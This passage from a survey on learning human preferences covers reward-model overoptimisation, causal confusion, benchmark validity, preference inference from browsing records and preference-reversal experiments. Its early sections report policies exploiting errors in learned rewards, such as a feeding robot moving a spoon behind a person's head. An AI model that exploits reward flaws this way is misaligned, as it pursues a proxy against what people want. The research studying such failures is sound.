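where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. By the best-of-$n$ formula, searching harder stops helping at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the result is no better than an unselected answer. The researchers chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with searches of up to 60,000.

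Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, each extra point of proxy score would still bring half a point of gold score on average. The proxy's errors must have been of another kind, perhaps rare among ordinary outputs but large when they occur.

Optimisation could reach a higher gold score when the proxies were larger or trained on more data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted choices hardly better than chance. Penalising KL divergence, a common safeguard, had much the same effect as stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

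Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements are the gold standard.

Gao's group had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ can't exceed

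$$\nu \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\nu$ is the standard deviation of the true reward among possible answers and $p$ is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from $\pi_0$ therefore stops paying once $K$ reaches roughly $\log(pM)$. A hundred times as much data justifies only about 4.6 more units of divergence. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about a quarter.

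Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, and the fitted curves explained about 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed language model had already written, and left testing with human preferences and a trained policy to future work.

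### Right choices for the wrong reasons

The overoptimisation curves don't show which errors the policy exploits. These errors can come from *causal confusion*, in which a learner rewards something that merely accompanied what people wanted. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in three simulated robot tasks. They generated comparisons from a known reward, trained a preference model on about 52,000 of them, then trained a policy on the learned reward.

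| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The preference model learned to reward a lower *signed* difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the distance. The two measures agree while the spoon is in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Its policy scored 277 under the learned reward, while a policy that fed the person properly scored 124, so the fault lay in the reward and not in how well the robot had learned to pursue it. The CoinRun agent similarly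 confused the coin with the end of the level, although CoinRun's designers had supplied the correct reward.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot's behaviour. But Tien and colleagues found across their experiments that better accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't reliably lead to better behaviour, and sometimes accompanied worse behaviour.

Recent preference models that write out their reasons before choosing have a similar problem. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. The preference model correctly prefers a kind reply to a clinical one, but its stated reason is that the kind reply uses bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements might learn to write lists. *R-Align* calls this *spurious correctness* and measures it as the share of correct choices whose stated reason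 does not match the reason in a reference judgement.

Two preference models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had accuracies within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks. On one, HelpSteer3, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct choices and 59% of RRM-32B's had the wrong reason. When researchers used each model to train the same language model, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance on separate tests improved under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B.

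Policies scored higher when their preference models were trained to give the right reason as well as the right choice. With 8-billion-parameter preference models, the policies averaged 59.7 on eight tests, compared with 57.6 when only the choice counted. With 14-billion-parameter models, they averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4. This fits the robot results, but it is less direct evidence of causal confusion, because the reason a model writes down may not be what determined its choice. The benchmark also used another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, to write the reference reasons and judge whether the models' reasons matched them.

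### New prompts and new judges

Distribution shift can cause large errors even before anyone optimises a policy. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained preference models on one dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim, either helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) or harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL).

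The study concerns *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one. This imitates a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The small teacher models had 1 billion parameters (Llama) and 1.7 billion (Qwen), and the student models had 8 billion. The table gives the accuracy of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, where guessing would score 50%.

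| Model and labels | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, original labels | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student, teacher's labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Student, teacher's labels, anchored | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Student, original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| *For comparison: student trained on each test dataset's own labels* | 79.3 | 72.6 | 77.3 |

The ordinary student beat its teacher on familiar data but was barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. The proposed remedy, *representation anchoring*, adds a penalty to the loss for changing the model's internal activations, measured as the average squared difference from those of a frozen copy of the original language model. The penalty is meant to keep training on one dataset from overwriting general knowledge that would have been useful on another.

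Across all the transfers in the study, ordinary students scored 6.37 points below models trained directly on the target dataset, and anchored students scored 5.45 points below. Students trained on the source dataset's original labels scored 5.22 points below, so anchoring removed most of the loss due to the weak teacher but not the loss due to the change of dataset. In one transfer, from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful with the Qwen models, the anchored student scored 56.8%, while the ordinary student and the teacher both scored 59.4%.

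The datasets differ in several ways. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People judged the answers in both, while GPT-4 judged those in UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate the effects of these differences. The judges may have different preferences. If so, even a perfect model of one group's preferences would mispredict the other's, and no method of preserving general knowledge could correct that without evidence about the second group.

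### Coverage and which comparisons to collect

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the harm that shift can do. Let $D_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of prompts and answers behind the preference data, and $D_\theta$ the distribution that the trained policy produces in use. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the preference model's root-mean-square error on $D_{\text{train}}$. The error in the policy's average reward is then at most $C(\theta)\,\varepsilon$, where the *coverage coefficient* is

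$$C(\theta) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\left[\left(\frac{D_\theta(x,y)}{D_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\right)^2\right]} \;\leq\; C_{\text{prompt}} \times C_{\text{policy}}.$$

The coefficient is 1 if nothing has shifted. It grows when the policy often produces cases that were rare in the data. If the data could never have contained such cases, the bound gives no guarantee. $C_{\text{prompt}}$ measures the change in what users ask, and $C_{\text{policy}}$ the change in how the system answers.

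For example, suppose 90% of the labelled prompts for a kitchen assistant concern recipes and 10% concern food allergies, but users ask about each equally often. Then

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{0.9\left(\tfrac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^2 + 0.1\left(\tfrac{0.5}{0.1}\right)^2} \approx 1.67.$$

If the assistant also uses best-of-$n$ and no two answers get the same score, $C_{\text{policy}}$ is $n/\sqrt{2n-1}$, or about 2.9 for 16 answers. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound on the error is about 0.48 for 16 answers and about 3.7 for 1,000. The larger bound is uninformative because an error on a scale from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1.

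More comparisons of the same kind can reduce $\varepsilon$ but leave $C$ unchanged. To reduce $C$, the developer has to collect comparisons on the prompts users send and the answers the current policy gives. If half of the labelled prompts had been about allergies, the bound for 16 answers would fall from 0.48 to 0.29. Further training changes the answers again, so the developer may need to collect more comparisons. Tien's group also recommends asking for new comparisons as learning proceeds.

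Tang and colleagues don't derive a rule for how many comparisons the developer should buy. Developers usually can't measure $\varepsilon$ either, because it depends on the true reward. The bound also assumes that this reward is fixed. A new user with different tastes changes the reward, and coverage of prompts and answers doesn't account for that change.

### Whether benchmark scores predict the result

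Developers often choose a preference model by its benchmark score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built one such benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, mostly from new human prompts. For most of the prompts, the model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. The researchers compared the scores of 113 preference models with how well each model chose among 16 answers on other tests. The correlation was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide for this use.

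The benchmark score was a much poorer guide to training. The researchers used 17 of the models to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Very low scores went with worse policies, but models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. Performance dropped sharply when the preference model came from a different lineage than the policy, even when both descended from the same base model. It also dropped when the two had trained on different sets of prompts. In these cases, some of the highest-scoring preference models failed to improve the policy. The score was probably a better guide to best-of-16 results because that method stays close to the original outputs, while PPO can move much further away. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring model's training recipe in their own set-up rather than use the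 finished model.

*R-Align* also reports that preference models' accuracy on three benchmarks had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with performance after RLHF. When a choice counted as correct only if its reason was also right, the correlations rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. This is promising, but Lai and colleagues compared only a handful of preference models, and had trained some of them to do well on this stricter measure.

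Benchmarks for individual tastes are weaker still. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-$n$ results and 0.37 with PPO results, and two other personalised benchmarks did worse. A measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking gave about 0.92 for both. All the rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the researchers had ranked only six models. If so, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

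### Comparing by regret

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't specify how to score a behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people comparing short clips of a robot add up the reward in each clip. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead compare *regret*, meaning how far each clip falls short of the best the robot could have done.

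Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it puts a mug on the shelf. In clip A, it starts ten steps from the shelf and walks three steps towards it. In clip B, it starts two steps from the shelf and walks three steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the usual model predicts that Ana will choose each half the time, although she would surely choose A.

If the effects of actions are certain and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip $c$ that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$ is

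$$\text{regret}(c) = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_T)\Big],$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state to someone who acts optimally from then on. Clip A has a regret of $-10 - (-3 - 7) = 0$, and clip B has a regret of $-2 - (-3 - 5) = 6$. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.998 that Ana chooses A.

Knox and his co-authors prove that unlimited comparisons made by regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, and that comparisons made by summed reward fail to do so in several settings. For example, adding 2 points to every step changes both clips' totals equally, so comparisons made by summed reward can't reveal the change, even though the robot would then gain a point for every step and might never put the mug down. Comparisons made by regret can reveal it, because if delay gained points, wandering off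 would not be a mistake and Ana would have no reason to prefer A.

Among people who had learned the rules and rewards of a small delivery game, the regret model predicted choices better than the summed-reward model did, and the rewards learned with it produced better policies. But these players knew the game, and people who can't tell what the best action would have been can't judge regret accurately.

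The distinction between regret and reward often disappears when people compare complete answers from a language model. Both answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows either of them, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. The distinction matters more when people compare clips of a robot, or single replies in the middle of a long conversation.

A learner that identifies the optimal policies in the past environment may still fail in a new one. Potential shaping leaves regret unchanged, so the learner can't tell from comparisons by regret whether Ben likes tea or the left button. Transfer can also fail if people judge by regret while the learner assumes that they add up rewards, because the learner then treats each action's regret as a lasting penalty. If walking straight across Ana's old kitchen meant bumping into the table, the robot learns that the straight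 path is bad in itself and keeps making the detour in a kitchen with no table.

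## Assistants that infer preferences from activity records

A web browser already records what its user searches for, clicks and buys, so an assistant that works in the browser doesn't need anyone to compare answers. The record is large, but most of the clicks express no preference. IRL would fit a reward function to this data, while several recent systems instead have a language model read the record and write down the user's preferences in ordinary sentences.

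### One request, from record to action

Suppose Ben asks his assistant to book him a flight to Lisbon for his sister's wedding. In the past year he has booked six flights, all for work and all at the lowest fare, because his employer won't pay for anything else. A typical assistant would handle the request like this:

1. It has recorded each of Ben's actions, with the time, the page address and what he clicked or typed.
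2. It divides the record into episodes, such as one flight booking.
3. It summarises what similar episodes have in common.
4. When the request arrives, it retrieves the memories that seem most relevant.
5. It gives those memories to a language model, which operates the browser.

The assistant can lose Ben's reason for buying cheap flights at almost any of these steps. The record shows that he sorted the flights by price and clicked the first one, but not why. Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2026) point out in *Beyond the Click* that logs record what people do, not what they may be thinking. If Ben read the travel policy at nine and booked at four, the two may end up in different episodes. The summary then turns six entries like "bought the cheapest flight for work" into "prefers cheap flights", which is shorter and fits every booking in the record but drops the condition that explained them. The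 request mentions a flight, so the assistant retrieves this memory and books a 5 a.m. departure with two changes.

Ben had only one option, as on the mornings when the drinks machine was out of coffee. If the summary kept the words "for work", the assistant still couldn't infer from it what he wants for a wedding, but it could detect that this information was missing.

Richer records could supply some of the missing context. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh et al., 2025) describes a system that turns screenshots and other observations into statements about the user, each with a level of confidence. For example, it can infer from a message thread with a friend that the user is preparing for a wedding. But high confidence should attach only to statements the evidence supports. If Ben made cheap bookings for six out of six work trips, that is strong evidence about what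 he prefers for work trips but very weak evidence about what he prefers for family ones.

Assistants can also infer the reasons for people's actions afterwards. Zerhoudi and Granitzer had language models label recorded actions with states such as following a promising lead or giving up. The labels improved predictions on a set of film ratings by up to 6.6%, but by only 1.8% compared with shuffled labels, so most of the gain didn't depend on the labels being right. They made almost no difference on web searches.

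### PersonaTrail and its memory method

*PersonaTrail* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for the whole process. Collecting real browsing histories would have put people's privacy at risk, so language-model agents produced them by browsing live websites on behalf of 200 invented users.

The researchers gave each user an age, a job, hobbies and a set of suitable websites. An agent explored each site and wrote templates for tasks that a user could do there. On a digital library site, for example, a template might be to browse one genre (the preference) and open a particular book (the target). The agent then carried out the task for five to eight books, all in the same genre, and the researchers added invented timestamps. The sessions look fairly natural by simple measures, with a median of 9 events compared with 8 in a log of real shoppers.

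The benchmark has two tasks. In *preference inference*, the request leaves out the preference, as in "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy". In *episodic grounding*, the agent has to return to a particular page, such as a recipe the user looked at last Tuesday. There are 2,524 requests, each involving one to three websites.

Yang and colleagues also propose a memory method called PACMEM. A language model first splits the history wherever the user seems to switch to a different activity, and PACMEM then joins neighbouring pieces that serve the same goal. Each episode becomes a *factual memory* with a title, times, page addresses and the actions taken. PACMEM groups factual memories with similar wording, and the language model writes a *preference memory* for each group, describing what recurs in it. When a request arrives, PACMEM finds the six closest memories of each type. The language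 model scores their relevance from 0 to 10, and PACMEM passes on at most three factual memories and four preference memories, all scoring 5 or more.

The table shows how often an agent using the language model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded. In preference inference, the agent succeeds if it visits the right website, reaches a suitable page and applies the preference.

| What the agent received from the history | Preference, one site | Preference, several sites | Past page, one site | Past page, several sites |
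|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Reusable workflows (AWM) | 28.0 | 1.7 | 9.4 | 17.8 |
| General lessons (ReasoningBank) | 46.5 | 13.7 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| A single profile of the user | 42.1 | 20.2 | 16.6 | 1.8 |
| PACMEM memories | 53.6 | 25.4 | 64.8 | 39.0 |
| The relevant sessions, not summarised | 84.5 | 27.1 | 61.3 | 15.9 |

*Percentage of requests completed.*

AWM and ReasoningBank, two earlier methods for remembering how to do tasks, tend to discard preferences. For example, one user had read blog articles in the category "Moloco Ads" in four sessions, but AWM stored the steps for browsing the blog with the category left blank, and ReasoningBank stored advice about "specific product lines". The summary of Ben's flights had the opposite error, since it kept the preference but left out the circumstances.

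The researchers picked out the relevant sessions for the agent in the last row, which isn't realistic, but the result suggests how much PACMEM loses. For preferences on a single site, the agent did far better with the original sessions (84.5%) than with PACMEM's memories (53.6%). With another model, Gemini-3-Flash, the figures were 72.2% and 60.0%. Some of the difference must come from retrieving the wrong memories and some from summarising sessions badly, but this comparison can't separate the two. PACMEM's summaries were better than the original sessions for finding a past page, especially across several sites. The details a summary should keep therefore depend on the later request, which the assistant doesn't yet know when it writes the summary.

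### Why counting works once the type is known

Yang and colleagues checked whether a simple count could solve their benchmark. For requests about one site, a program that picked the most common value in the whole history found the right preference only 6.9% of the time. Giving it only the relevant sessions raised this to 41.4%, and also specifying the type of preference, such as genre, raised it to 86.0%. A language model given the whole history without this help was right 61.9% of the time.

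The type of preference matters so much because it determines which clicks are relevant. Suppose a user's sessions on a film site contain 30 clicks on "Search", 12 on a cookie banner, 6 on "Mystery" and 6 on a filter for highly rated films. The most common click, "Search", doesn't indicate the user's taste. Excluding "Search" and the cookie banner still leaves "Mystery" tied with the filter. A program that knows the request is about genre can exclude the filter too, which leaves only "Mystery".

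Yang and colleagues conclude that the real inference is deciding which sessions, which type of preference and which clicks matter. This is fair, but the 86% also shows how little remains to be inferred after that, because of how they made the histories. The first time an agent chose a preference for a user on a site, the system locked it for every later session there. It also stopped the agent from adding a second preference of the same kind, such as another film genre. Each test request came from the same template as the past sessions and had the same locked preference.

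PersonaTrail therefore tests *recurrence* (applying a preference again in the kind of situation where the user has already expressed it) rather than transfer. Ben's problem couldn't arise in it, because he would have a single fare preference on the airline's site and every test request would follow it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume one stable preference of each kind, and suggest adding users with several or changing preferences. Testing transfer would be harder. The researchers could hold back whole templates, but an invented user has only the preferences they assigned, so a truly new situation would have no right answer to compare with the assistant's.

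### AdaptArena: one example of each preference

*AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) gives the assistant only one example of each preference, whereas a PersonaTrail user expresses each one several times. Its ten invented users each have twelve preferences, on matters such as brand, diet, means of transport and the order in which they sort products. An agent that knew each preference acted it out once, producing 120 recordings. The 480 test requests don't mention the preferences and use the same three sites: a shop, a forum and a map.

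If a recording shows a user checking the driving time between two universities, the assistant might be asked in a test how long it takes to get from Cornell Tech to the Empire State Building. The route is new, but the site, the kind of question and the preference for driving are the same. This is also recurrence, but the assistant has much less evidence to use.

The researchers' own method, AdaptiveAgent, retrieves the two recordings whose screenshots best match the request. A small language model describes the preference it infers from them, and the agent acts on that description.

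| What the agent received | Success with Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|
| No history | 7.71% |
| AdaptiveAgent's description | 15.62% |
| All twelve of the user's preferences | 68.33% |
| Only the preferences the request needed | 82.92% |

The recordings contained the necessary information. Two people who watched 60 of them identified the preference in 85.83% of cases on average. AdaptiveAgent retrieved the right kind of recording for 71.88% of requests, but its behaviour matched the preference in only 22.50% to 29.79% across six models. Most of the failures to match the preference therefore came after retrieval. Even when Gemini-3-Pro's behaviour matched, it completed the task less than half the time, because of problems such as failed clicks and not stopping at the right time, so a low success rate partly reflects how well the agent can use a website.

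Some matches may also be luck. Agents matched the user's choice between the wishlist and the shopping cart in 63.3% of cases but retrieved the right recording in only 5%. With two options, guessing would be right about half the time. However, Gemini-3-Pro's success rate fell to 7.50% when the researchers gave it the history of a user with contrary preferences, so the modest overall gain seems to depend on having the right person's history.

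The difference between the last two rows of the table is especially relevant to Ben. An agent given all twelve preferences doesn't have to infer anything about the user, but it still has to decide which preferences apply. In one failure, the agent correctly used the preference for European cheese when searching for blue cheese, but it also applied the user's usual sort order, which was irrelevant to the request, and got the wrong result.

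Half of AdaptArena's requests need two preferences that appeared separately in the history, which is the closest it comes to a new situation. Gemini-3-Pro with AdaptiveAgent succeeded on 22.92% of the requests that needed one preference and 8.33% of those that needed two. Shin and colleagues take this as evidence that combining preferences is a major difficulty, but the drop may just reflect the need to get two preferences right. If the agent handled each preference independently, with a 22.92% chance of success, it would get both right only about 5% of the time.

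### Stated preferences and past selections

Real users can say what they want in situations the researchers didn't plan. *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 computer scientists who used a system that writes reports from research papers. For each question, the system proposed actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and the participants selected the ones they wanted. They made 8,103 of these decisions over five weeks.

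In a follow-up, 18 participants each wrote ten new questions. For each question, GPT-4.1 proposed four actions based on each of four kinds of information, and the participants again selected the ones they wanted.

| What GPT-4.1 received besides the question | Share of its actions selected |
|---|---|
| The user's past questions and selections (revealed preferences) | 0.857 ± 0.027 |
| Nothing | 0.817 ± 0.030 |
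| Five rules written by the user (stated preferences) | 0.741 ± 0.034 |
| Research papers picked by the user | 0.682 ± 0.036 |

Past selections clearly worked better than stated preferences, though the comparison isn't quite even, because it was between a long list of concrete examples and five general rules. Stated preferences did worse than the question alone, with no information about the user. Past selections did better than the question alone, but by so little that the two intervals overlap.

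In an earlier part of the study, GPT-5 had to predict which actions a user had selected, on a measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored about 0.50. It scored 0.683 with the user's full history of selections, 0.631 with five rules that a model had inferred from that history, and 0.603 with the user's own five rules. Condensing the history into rules therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gap between the history and the user's own rules. The advantage of revealed preferences here seems to come more from the detail in the record than from people not knowing what they want.

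Part of what the record lacks is the user's purpose. Five months later, participants made their selections again for some of their old questions. Their new choices predicted the original ones with a score of only 0.672, hardly better than GPT-5's 0.664 on the same questions. One participant had first asked for short definitions in a report on fall detection because they suited an audience, and later rejected them because they "already know what a fall is". The record contained the selection but not the audience, just as Ben's contained the fare but not the employer. (Whether people's underlying preferences also change over time is a separate question.)

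DRACULA tests a little more than recurrence, because the participants later asked new questions and judged the results themselves. But Balepur and colleagues studied only one kind of task, and didn't test whether someone's choices about research reports predict what they want from, say, a travel assistant.

### From shopping sessions to other choices

In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 46 people's Amazon sessions to try to predict their survey answers about personality and attitudes to shopping. For each action, a language model reconstructed what else was on the page and suggested beliefs that would explain the choice. This addresses part of the problem of unknown options, although a page shows only what was available, not what the shopper noticed. The system kept up to 50 varied beliefs per person, wrote seven possible descriptions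 of that person and combined the predictions based on those descriptions.

In the test closest to ordinary shopping, the system learned from 70% of each person's sessions and predicted which of 11 product categories they would shop for in the rest. For all 27 people, at least one of its top three guesses was right. Guessing the three most popular categories was enough to get one right for 24 people. On a measure that balances missed categories against wrong guesses, the system scored 0.567, the same as a language model that reasoned directly from the raw record.

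This also mostly tests recurrence, because repeating each person's earlier categories found 69% of the later ones. Categories that a person hadn't shopped in before would test transfer more directly, but Chen and colleagues don't report results for them separately.

Claude Opus 4.6 also predicted a shopper's exact next action more accurately with the inferred descriptions. It was right 25.69% of the time, compared with 17.06% with descriptions based on interviews and surveys and 19.09% with no description. Chen and colleagues warn that the inferred descriptions may have done better simply because their format suited the task. They also mention holding back sessions only for the category test, so the descriptions may have been based partly on the sessions being predicted.

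Predicting survey answers from shopping records requires inferring something the records don't contain. On 12 questions about shopping attitudes, the system's answers were off by an average of 0.94 points on a five-point scale. On personality, they were off by 0.76 points. Giving everyone the group's average scores would have reduced this error to 0.66, although the system didn't have those averages, which come from the test answers. The average correlation between the system's predictions and people's real personality scores was 0.10, with an interval that included zero. The shopping records therefore gave the system very little information about how these people differed in personality.

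Chen and colleagues also built a prototype banking app that uses the shopping descriptions to decide which financial tools and offers to display. This would be transfer in the full sense, from one kind of choice to another. They present the app as an illustration and leave a controlled test to future work.

### Simulating individuals

Researchers have also built simulations of individual people from interviews or surveys instead of activity records. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Park and colleagues based simulations on two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 72.8% of the time. People matched their own answers 79.5% of the time two weeks later, so the simulations came fairly close to the practical limit on accuracy. This is good evidence that a model can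 generalise from interview answers to survey answers, but weaker evidence that it can predict what people would do in an unfamiliar situation.

Simulations built from less information, or tested on choices, have done worse. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) used only the demographics and personality of 341 people, and found that the simulations' beliefs changed in systematically different ways from the people's. In one experiment from *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), simulations predicted less than 60% of individual choices. The human participants showed the *attraction effect*, in which adding a slightly worse version of one option makes people more likely to choose the better version, but the simulations did not.

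The Boltzmann model assumes that adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the existing ones, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It therefore can't reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding an option makes people more likely to choose a similar but better one. An assistant using this model could predict a person's choices between two flights perfectly and still be wrong about which of the two they would take once the airline offers a third.

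## Preferences that change or form in the new situation

If adding a third flight can change which of two flights Ben would take, he may have no underlying preference between the two for an assistant to infer. The loss formula for Ana's two kitchens assumes that she has a reward $r$ before she moves and keeps it afterwards, so the robot only has to infer it.

Ana's wishes could differ between situations for several reasons. If she wants soup on cold days and salad on hot ones, her preference is stable, and one reward function covers both as long as the state includes the weather. If she gives up coffee, her preference has changed over time. She may also have no preference until she has to choose. For example, she needs tiles for her new kitchen, has never thought about tiles before, and makes up her mind in the shop while looking at six samples. If the shop had shown her six other samples,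 she might have wanted something else.

For the soup, the robot needs a record that includes the weather. For the coffee, it should probably trust recent evidence over old. But no record of Ana's past contains her choice of tiles, and if the robot asks her, how it asks may help determine her answer.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Psychologists found early evidence for this last possibility in gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payout. In one pair, both bets were worth about \$3.95 on average. The safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1, while the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing \$2.

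In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the safer and the riskier bet in each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. If both answers reflected the same values, the students would have asked more for the bets they had chosen. They picked the safer bet 51% of the time, but in about five sixths of those cases they put a higher price on the riskier one. For 127 of the students, this happened every time they had picked the safer bet.

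The opposite pattern was rare. When students picked the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher in only about 6% of cases. Carelessness can't explain this difference, because random mistakes would have produced both kinds of reversal about equally often.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not by enough. When they choose, they can compare the bets feature by feature, and the winning amount has less influence. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. Differences in the possible losses affected only which bet people chose, and differences in the possible winnings affected only the prices they set.

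The reversals also occurred in a third experiment, in which 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with one student who had three times chosen a near-certain 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600. His final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the risky one. Given these answers, a trader could sell him the risky bet for 550 points, exchange it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would lose 150 points without playing either bet, and the trader could repeat the cycle, which is known as a money pump. The researchers interviewed 11 of the students who had reversed. Six changed some answers after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about the money pump, and two insisted that their original answers were right.

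These results are a problem for methods, such as Jeon and colleagues' framework, that combine different kinds of evidence to infer one reward. A learner given the price Ana would charge for each of her old pans could wrongly predict which pan she would keep. Adding some of her choices to the data wouldn't fix this, because no single reward fits both the prices and the choices, and a Boltzmann model would treat the conflict as noise. Lichtenstein and Slovic recommend being suspicious of any attempt to infer people's utilities from bids or choices.

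Slovic later defended the broader view that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever the question makes prominent. The bets alone don't prove this, because the students may have had stable preferences and been bad at setting prices. In that case, the nine who revised their answers were correcting a mistake. But an experimenter who presses people until they are consistent may be helping to create the preference they end up with.

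### Whether experience uncovers a preference or shapes it

The economist Charles Plott was more optimistic. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*, that people learn what they want through reflection and practice. If he is right, a robot should discount Ana's first reactions and wait until her choices become stable. Braga and Starmer (2005) explain in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* that results like the reversals would then be errors in what people say they prefer, and would not be evidence against the standard theory of preference.

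*Preference Discovery* distinguishes learning about the world from learning about one's own tastes. Ana may have to learn how quickly her new induction hob boils water, and also whether she enjoys cooking on it. A model with a fixed reward and changing beliefs can easily represent the first kind of learning. Plott's hypothesis also covers the second.

*Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?* (Tufano, 2008) tested this question with a drink made of equal parts vinegar and Lucozade. Two hundred students tasted the mixture and then stated the smallest payment they would accept to drink 60 ml of it. They did this six times, in groups of five or seven. After each round, the experimenters announced the group's middle figure as the price, and everyone who had asked for less drank the mixture and was paid that price.

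Chance alone decided who was in which group, so if practice only helped people discover how much they disliked the drink, the group averages should have stayed similar. They drifted apart. In the first round, differences between groups accounted for 17% of the variation in what people asked for, and by the sixth they accounted for 57%. Within each group, people had moved towards the price they kept seeing. Tufano gives a simple version of this *shaping* hypothesis, in which a person's next figure is

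$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \theta\,(p_{t-1} - b_{t-1}),$$

where $b$ is the payment the person asks for, $p$ is the announced price, and $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\theta = 0.5$, someone who asked for £1.00 and saw a price of 60p would ask for 80p next time.

The students' answers became more alike within each group, but different groups converged on different figures. A learner that inferred preferences only after the answers had converged would have attributed different tastes to people who had started out much the same.

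But hardly anyone has a prior opinion about the price of drinking vinegar, and people are most likely to be influenced by others in cases like this. Tufano notes that repeated trading has removed anomalies in several other studies, and that a similar experiment found no significant movement towards the price. He also tried to sway people before the first round by showing them arbitrary figures from 5p to £1.25, but these had no significant effect on how much they asked for. Ana has made tea for years, so her wish to have the mugs near the kettle is probably much more settled than her taste in tiles.

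Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recounts that Kahneman and Tversky's best-known paper treated departures from standard theory as mistakes that people would normally correct if they could, and that Kahneman later rejected a similar argument when Plott made it. Plott also defended the theory on practical grounds. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, he accepts that direct tests can reject rational choice theory, but says that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. IRL researchers could defend the fixed reward function in the same way.

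### Choosing ahead and choosing now

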